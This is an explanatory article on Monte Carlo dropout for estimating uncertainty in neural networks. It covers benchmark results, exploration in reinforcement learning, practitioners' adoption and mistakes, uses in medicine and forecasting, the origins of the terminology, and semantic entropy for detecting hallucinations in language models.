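Better calibration did not always mean better predictions. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, penalises inaccuracy as well as poor calibration. On ImageNet, MC dropout had a median Brier score of 0.754, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.733, while the ensemble scored 0.667. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble in one case, on a dataset of advertising clicks, once Ovadia and colleagues had scrambled more than 60% of the categorical data.

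The ensemble may do better because separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions, whereas all of dropout's passes use parts of the same network. Size seems a less likely reason, since doubling the width of a single network did not help. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, but that still means training and storing five networks, so MC dropout keeps the advantage for anyone who has only one and cannot train more.

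Ovadia and colleagues also ran tests similar to Gal's ostrich example. They gave pictures of letters to LeNet networks trained on digits, and most of the methods gave confident answers. They also trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. The ensemble did best and MC dropout beat the ordinary network, but even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident. None of these methods would have reliably recognized the ostrich as unfamiliar. The image networks in these tests had at most 50 layers, so the ranking may not hold for much larger models.

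### Exploring with dropout

Gal's last example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent moves around a flat simulated world, gaining reward for reaching some objects and losing it for reaching others. A network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The agent has to balance taking actions that already look good against trying ones it knows little about.

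The standard method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability, epsilon, it takes a random one. These random choices ignore past results, so an action that has failed a hundred times is as likely to be picked as one that has never been tried. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the world from the agent's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. The agent therefore sometimes tries actions whose value is uncertain, but rarely those it knows to be bad. Gal's version only requires running the network once with dropout on and taking the action with the highest output.

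The Thompson sampling agent learned faster than the epsilon-greedy one. In Gal and Ghahramani's version of the experiment, it reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training after an initial period of random moves, while epsilon-greedy took 175. The Thompson agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still exploring, whereas epsilon-greedy had stopped exploring by then. However, only the Thompson agent was trained with dropout, which Gal says also prevented overfitting, so some of the gain may have come from better training rather than from Thompson sampling.

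Gal admits two weaknesses. If the network underestimates its uncertainty, the agent may behave strangely. And if the network is too simple to fit its data, the agent will stay uncertain however much it explores.

Osband and colleagues pointed to another weakness: drawing a new sample at every step can make exploration extremely inefficient. The agent acts on a different function each time it moves, which is the same mistake as in the jagged curves. They demonstrated the problem on a chain of states with a small reward near the start and a large one at the far end. To find the large reward, an agent has to keep going in one direction for many steps. They wrote that any agent that does not explore over several steps needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average to learn, where N is the length of the chain. That is 611 episodes for 20 states and more than 500,000 for 30.

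The agent in "Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" had a network with several separate outputs. It picked one at random and followed it for a whole episode, which let it learn long chains of states. It failed when it picked a new output at every step. The paper includes no test of dropout on the chains, but Gal's agent also samples anew at every step, by drawing a new dropout mask. Keeping one mask for a whole episode would be an easy improvement.

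Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested dropout in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, comparing about 50 variants of different methods on contextual bandit problems, such as deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choice has no effect on what comes next. These problems need no long-term plan, so drawing a new mask for each decision is the right procedure.

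Dropout with settings tuned on the mushroom data had an average rank of 20.3, ahead of the three neural networks that used epsilon-greedy, at 23.2 to 24.4. Two epsilon-greedy agents with simpler, linear models did slightly better, at 18.1 and 19.6. With the settings the researchers first guessed, dropout ranked 30.5, behind a network that did not deliberately explore. Riquelme and colleagues note that they did not test an agent that used dropout only in training, so they also could not separate the effect of better exploration from that of better training.

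They also designed a problem, the wheel bandit, that is hard to solve without exploring. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The others usually give about 1, but for a small share of inputs one of them gives 50. In a difficult version, where fewer than 10% of inputs offered the large reward, dropout with the guessed settings lost 8% more reward, relative to the best possible choices, than an agent choosing at random. Tuned dropout lost 63% as much as the random agent, the best epsilon-greedy neural network 67%, and one of the linear epsilon-greedy agents 33%. An agent that used exact Bayesian regression on the network's last hidden layer lost only 11% as much. Redrawing the masks cannot explain dropout's poor result here, because each decision is separate from the others. The passes probably agreed too closely about actions the agent had hardly tried.

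## How practitioners took up the method and its vocabulary

No public count of the post's readers seems to exist. Gal ended the post by asking researchers who used the results to cite the paper, so many of the people the post persuaded probably appear in the record only as readers of the paper. The paper's standing is easier to establish, since Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2016 Paper* (2026) ranks it first among papers from the 2016 conference. Citation counts may understate its reach because people cite different versions. For example, appliedAI's 2022 seminar slides, *Robustly representing uncertainty through sampling*, list the work among "the most famous approaches" to approximate Bayesian inference but cite a short workshop version from 2015.

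Gal also spread the method through talks, software and workshops. His CV lists talks at Microsoft Research, Google, OpenAI and NASA in 2015 and 2016. It also lists contributions to Keras, a popular deep learning library, including dropout for recurrent networks. He was the lead organiser of workshops on Bayesian deep learning at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which drew more than 2,000 people in 2016 and again in 2017. Someone who started using MC dropout in those years could have heard of it in any of these ways.

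Even using the post's title is weak evidence that a writer had read the post, because Gal and Ghahramani reused the title on their 2015 NIPS poster, along with the phrase "without changing a thing". They also pointed visitors to the online demos. Other wording spread through Gal's thesis. *Introduction to Model Uncertainty*, a blog tutorial from 2020, warns of models "just guessing at random" and suggests asking whether to use more diverse data, change the model or "be careful when making a decision". The first two questions are in the post, but the third appears only in the thesis, so the tutorial's wording probably came from the thesis.

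### Readers who tried it

The most informative direct response came from Hendrik Weideman, who was helping plankton researchers label images. The species in a lake change with the seasons, so his classifier needed to detect species absent from its training data, a practical case of Gal's ostrich problem. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Weideman calls Gal's post "excellent" and tries the method on everyday images as a first step.

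He trained a network on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with dropout in every layer, then showed it apples, which are not among the dataset's ten classes. He ran each apple through the network 50 times and averaged the softmax outputs. The network classified some red apples as automobiles and some green ones as frogs, with average probabilities above 0.9. To produce an average that high, more than 40 of the 50 passes must have given the same wrong label a probability above one half. The passes largely agreed, so looking at their spread would not have helped much.

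Weideman shows a selection of apples but does not say how many the network misclassified this confidently. He suggests that ten very different classes may not force a network to learn detailed features, that softmax may hide differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or that MC dropout may be too crude for images. His experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the ostrich example could fail even with dropout throughout the network.

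Programmers on the fast.ai forum, run by a group that teaches practical deep learning, were more enthusiastic but reported no results. The thread *Uncertainty in Deep Learning (Bayesian networks, Gaussian processes)* opens with Gal's post and thesis. Its first contributor wanted to see whether a text classifier's uncertainty would be high on examples that a person would find difficult, and to use that uncertainty to choose which examples to label by hand. Another wanted uncertainty estimates for structured data. Later replies point to code in PyTorch, another deep learning library, and eventually to a guide for fast.ai's own software.

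Gal's work sometimes drew little interest elsewhere. In September 2017, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, posted a link to his thesis. It received one comment, from someone who could not find the link, and three points.

### What the short recipes left out

The first contributor to the fast.ai thread noticed that an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, seemed to omit τ, which supplies the observation noise. Gal's own shorter code omits it too. The formula on the 2015 poster includes the noise term, but the five lines of Python beside it only take the variance of ten passes. Gal showed the same lines two years later in his talk on Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*

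Leaving out the noise is reasonable for someone who wants only model uncertainty, but it makes error bars too narrow for predicting an actual measurement. In the worked example with five passes near 1, it would reduce the standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.14.

Some code pasted into the fast.ai thread has a more serious problem. It runs the network ten times, calculates the entropy of each pass, and averages the results. Entropy is high when a pass spreads its probability over several labels and zero when it puts all of it on one. The average is only the term that Gal subtracts when he calculates mutual information. In his example where half the passes give all their probability to dog and half to cat, the code would return an uncertainty of zero.

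A June 2016 blog post, *Making Deep Networks Probabilistic via Test-time Dropout*, presents the method as a "free upgrade" and cites Gal's papers but not his post. It advises readers who are unhappy with their uncertainty estimates to add more dropout layers to the trained network. The new layers would increase the spread of the predictions, but the network was not trained with them, and Gal's derivation covers only dropout that was present in training.

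Textbooks and software guides brought the method to people who might never read a research paper. Aurélien Géron's widely used textbook *Hands-On Machine Learning with Scikit-Learn, Keras, and TensorFlow* teaches MC dropout with a few lines of code and credits the paper. Posit (2018), which makes software for the R programming language, published a guide that covers the method and also explains different kinds of uncertainty.

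### Medicine and forecasting

By September 2016, Gal could survey uses of the technique in language processing, medical diagnosis, bioinformatics, image processing and autonomous driving. One of the earliest was Bayesian SegNet, which Alex Kendall, Vijay Badrinarayanan and Roberto Cipolla presented in November 2015. It labels every pixel of an image and uses repeated passes to map the uncertainty in those labels.

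Uncertainty estimates had an obvious use in medicine, where a doctor can check the cases in which a network's prediction is uncertain. Christian Leibig and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), using networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The researchers ranked the photographs by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain for a doctor and measured performance on the rest. Britain's National Health Service recommends detecting at least 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clearing at least 80% of those without it. The networks passed both thresholds with between 0% and 20% of the photographs set aside, depending on the network and the difficulty of the task.

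Referral is a less demanding use of MC dropout than many others, because the error bars can all be too narrow as long as the difficult photographs still rank as more uncertain than the easy ones. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), a summary of the paper on the blog Live Free or Dichotomize, reports that the method could not separate the causes of uncertainty and so did not work well for recognising unfamiliar images, which are harder. Leibig and colleagues wrote more cautiously that sensitivity to such images depended on the task.

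In *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (2017), Lingxue Zhu and Nikolay Laptev of Uber predicted daily trips in eight cities and put error bars on their forecasts. One part of their network, the encoder, summarised recent history, and a second part made the forecast. To test whether the error bars were the right width, they checked how often the true number of trips fell within bars meant to contain it 95% of the time.

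With dropout only in the second part, the error bars contained the true value 78% of the time on average. Adding dropout to the encoder raised this to 91%, and adding observation noise raised it to 95%. Zhu and Laptev estimated the noise from the network's errors on held-out data, so they didn't have to guess Gal's length-scale. Their results suggest that two common shortcuts, using dropout only near the end of a network and omitting the noise, can both make forecasts overconfident.

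### Where the terms came from

People had warned against trusting softmax probabilities before Gal. Weideman cites work, already published when the post appeared, on images that look meaningless to people but that networks classify with high confidence. In 1991, Denker and LeCun had also tried to turn a network's raw outputs into better probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani put the warning memorably in June 2015, a month before the post, when they wrote that people often "erroneously" read softmax outputs as model confidence. The post made the point easier to understand with its example of averaging after the softmax instead of before it.

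The idea of a model that knows what it doesn't know is also older. *Knows What It Knows*, by Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh (2008), describes learning algorithms that may answer "I don't know" but must otherwise be accurate. Later uses of similar wording may not come from Gal either. *How to know when machine learning does not know*, by Papernot and Frosst (2019), describes a different method, which compares patterns in a network's internal layers with those from training examples to find unusual ones.

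The name "MC dropout" comes from the papers and does not appear in the main text of the post. Gal and Ghahramani first defined it as the average of the passes, but in the same paper they also used it for the uncertainty. Their second paper from June 2015, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, used the name for a way to make image classifiers more accurate. Dropout after convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters, had hurt accuracy when people ran the full network once at test time, and averaging 50 passes solved this problem.

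Averaging improved established networks only slightly. In the poster's results, it reduced the CIFAR-10 test error of three of them from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32% and from 7.95% to 7.71%. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the name became associated with uncertainty instead.

"Aleatoric" and "epistemic", the usual names for observation noise and model uncertainty, do not appear in the post. Towards Data Science's *Knowing known unknowns with deep neural networks* traces their modern use to the philosopher Ian Hacking's history of probability, and engineers were using them well before Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper made them common in deep learning. Posit's guide credits the distinction between the two to that paper, and Kendall explained the distinction to a wider audience in a blog post, *Bayesian deep learning for safe AI*.

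Kendall and Gal also improved the method. The post assumed the same observation noise for every input, but they had the network predict the noise as a second output, σ. For each training example, the network minimises

error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

If the error is 3, predicting σ = 1 gives a loss of 4.5, while σ = 3 gives about 1.6, so a larger σ lowers the loss where errors are large. If the error is only 0.1, σ = 1 gives a loss of 0.005 and σ = 3 gives 1.1, so predicting a large σ everywhere would raise the loss where errors are small. When making a prediction, Kendall and Gal add the average of σ² over the passes to the variance of the predictions. This addresses one of Osband and colleagues' complaints, that the original method could not show that some regions were noisier than others. The noise estimate also needs only one pass, which is useful in systems that must respond quickly.

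The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Posit's guide describes epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that unlimited data should reduce to zero. By this definition, the spread from a fixed dropout rate cannot be purely epistemic, since it can remain large however much data the network is trained on. Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009) that the boundary between the two depends on the model and its purpose. A coin toss is random to someone who sees only the result, but much less so to someone who can measure the coin's speed and spin.

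Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. They also find that the usual information-based measures can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure, though they are still useful for choosing new data. One of the co-authors is Mark van der Wilk, whom Gal thanked in the post for discussing the approximation. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Bálint Mucsányi, Michael Kirchhof and Seong Joon Oh tested many methods on ImageNet, including MC dropout, and found that none gave a pair of estimates that cleanly separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

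### Cost and language models

MC dropout remains a standard baseline against which researchers compare new methods. Its main practical drawback is still the repeated passes, since ten take roughly ten times the computation of one. When a network has dropout only near the end, a program can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last few, but the Uber forecasts and the tests on distorted images both suggest that this faster version gives much worse uncertainty estimates. Finding a good dropout rate takes more computation still, and in *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall call the necessary search "prohibitive" for large models.

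A more basic obstacle with large language models is that many are trained without dropout. Google's PaLM, from 2022, used none in its main training, though its developers usually added some when they adapted the model to particular tasks. Developers often pass over most of the training text only once, which leaves less overfitting for dropout to prevent. Houjun Liu, John Bauer and Christopher Manning tested dropout under these conditions in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), using models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the models did better on language tasks when trained without it. Gal's "for free" depended on models already being trained with dropout, which was almost universal in 2015. A model trained without it has no dropout to leave on when making predictions, as the post's method requires. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely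 publish such training details.

Gal has since worked on a method that needs no dropout. Sebastian Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Gal published it in *Nature* in 2024 as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. The method groups answers that mean the same thing, using another language model to check whether they imply each other, and then calculates the entropy of the groups.

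Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a composer died. If it answers Vienna every time, in different words, the semantic entropy is zero. If it answers Vienna five times and Salzburg five times, the entropy is about 0.69 in the simplest version of the calculation, and if it gives ten different cities, the entropy is about 2.3. Comparing the exact wording would make even the ten Vienna answers look uncertain.

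Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. It requires several answers to each question, so it adds computation much as MC dropout does. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues, including Gal, put the increase at five to ten times and trained a simple classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer.

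Semantic entropy and MC dropout both run one trained model repeatedly and treat disagreement among the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. But MC dropout changes the weights on each pass to represent different models that the data might support, while semantic entropy keeps the weights fixed and samples different words, so it does not isolate model uncertainty. For example, a model asked to name any member of the Beatles could give four different correct answers and have high semantic entropy.

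Like dropout, semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. The abstract on the *Deep Learning* page of OATML, Gal's research group at Oxford, limits the method to "confabulations", which are "arbitrary and incorrect" answers. A model that has learned a false fact and repeats it every time would have a semantic entropy close to zero, much as Weideman's network classified some of his apples as frogs with high confidence.
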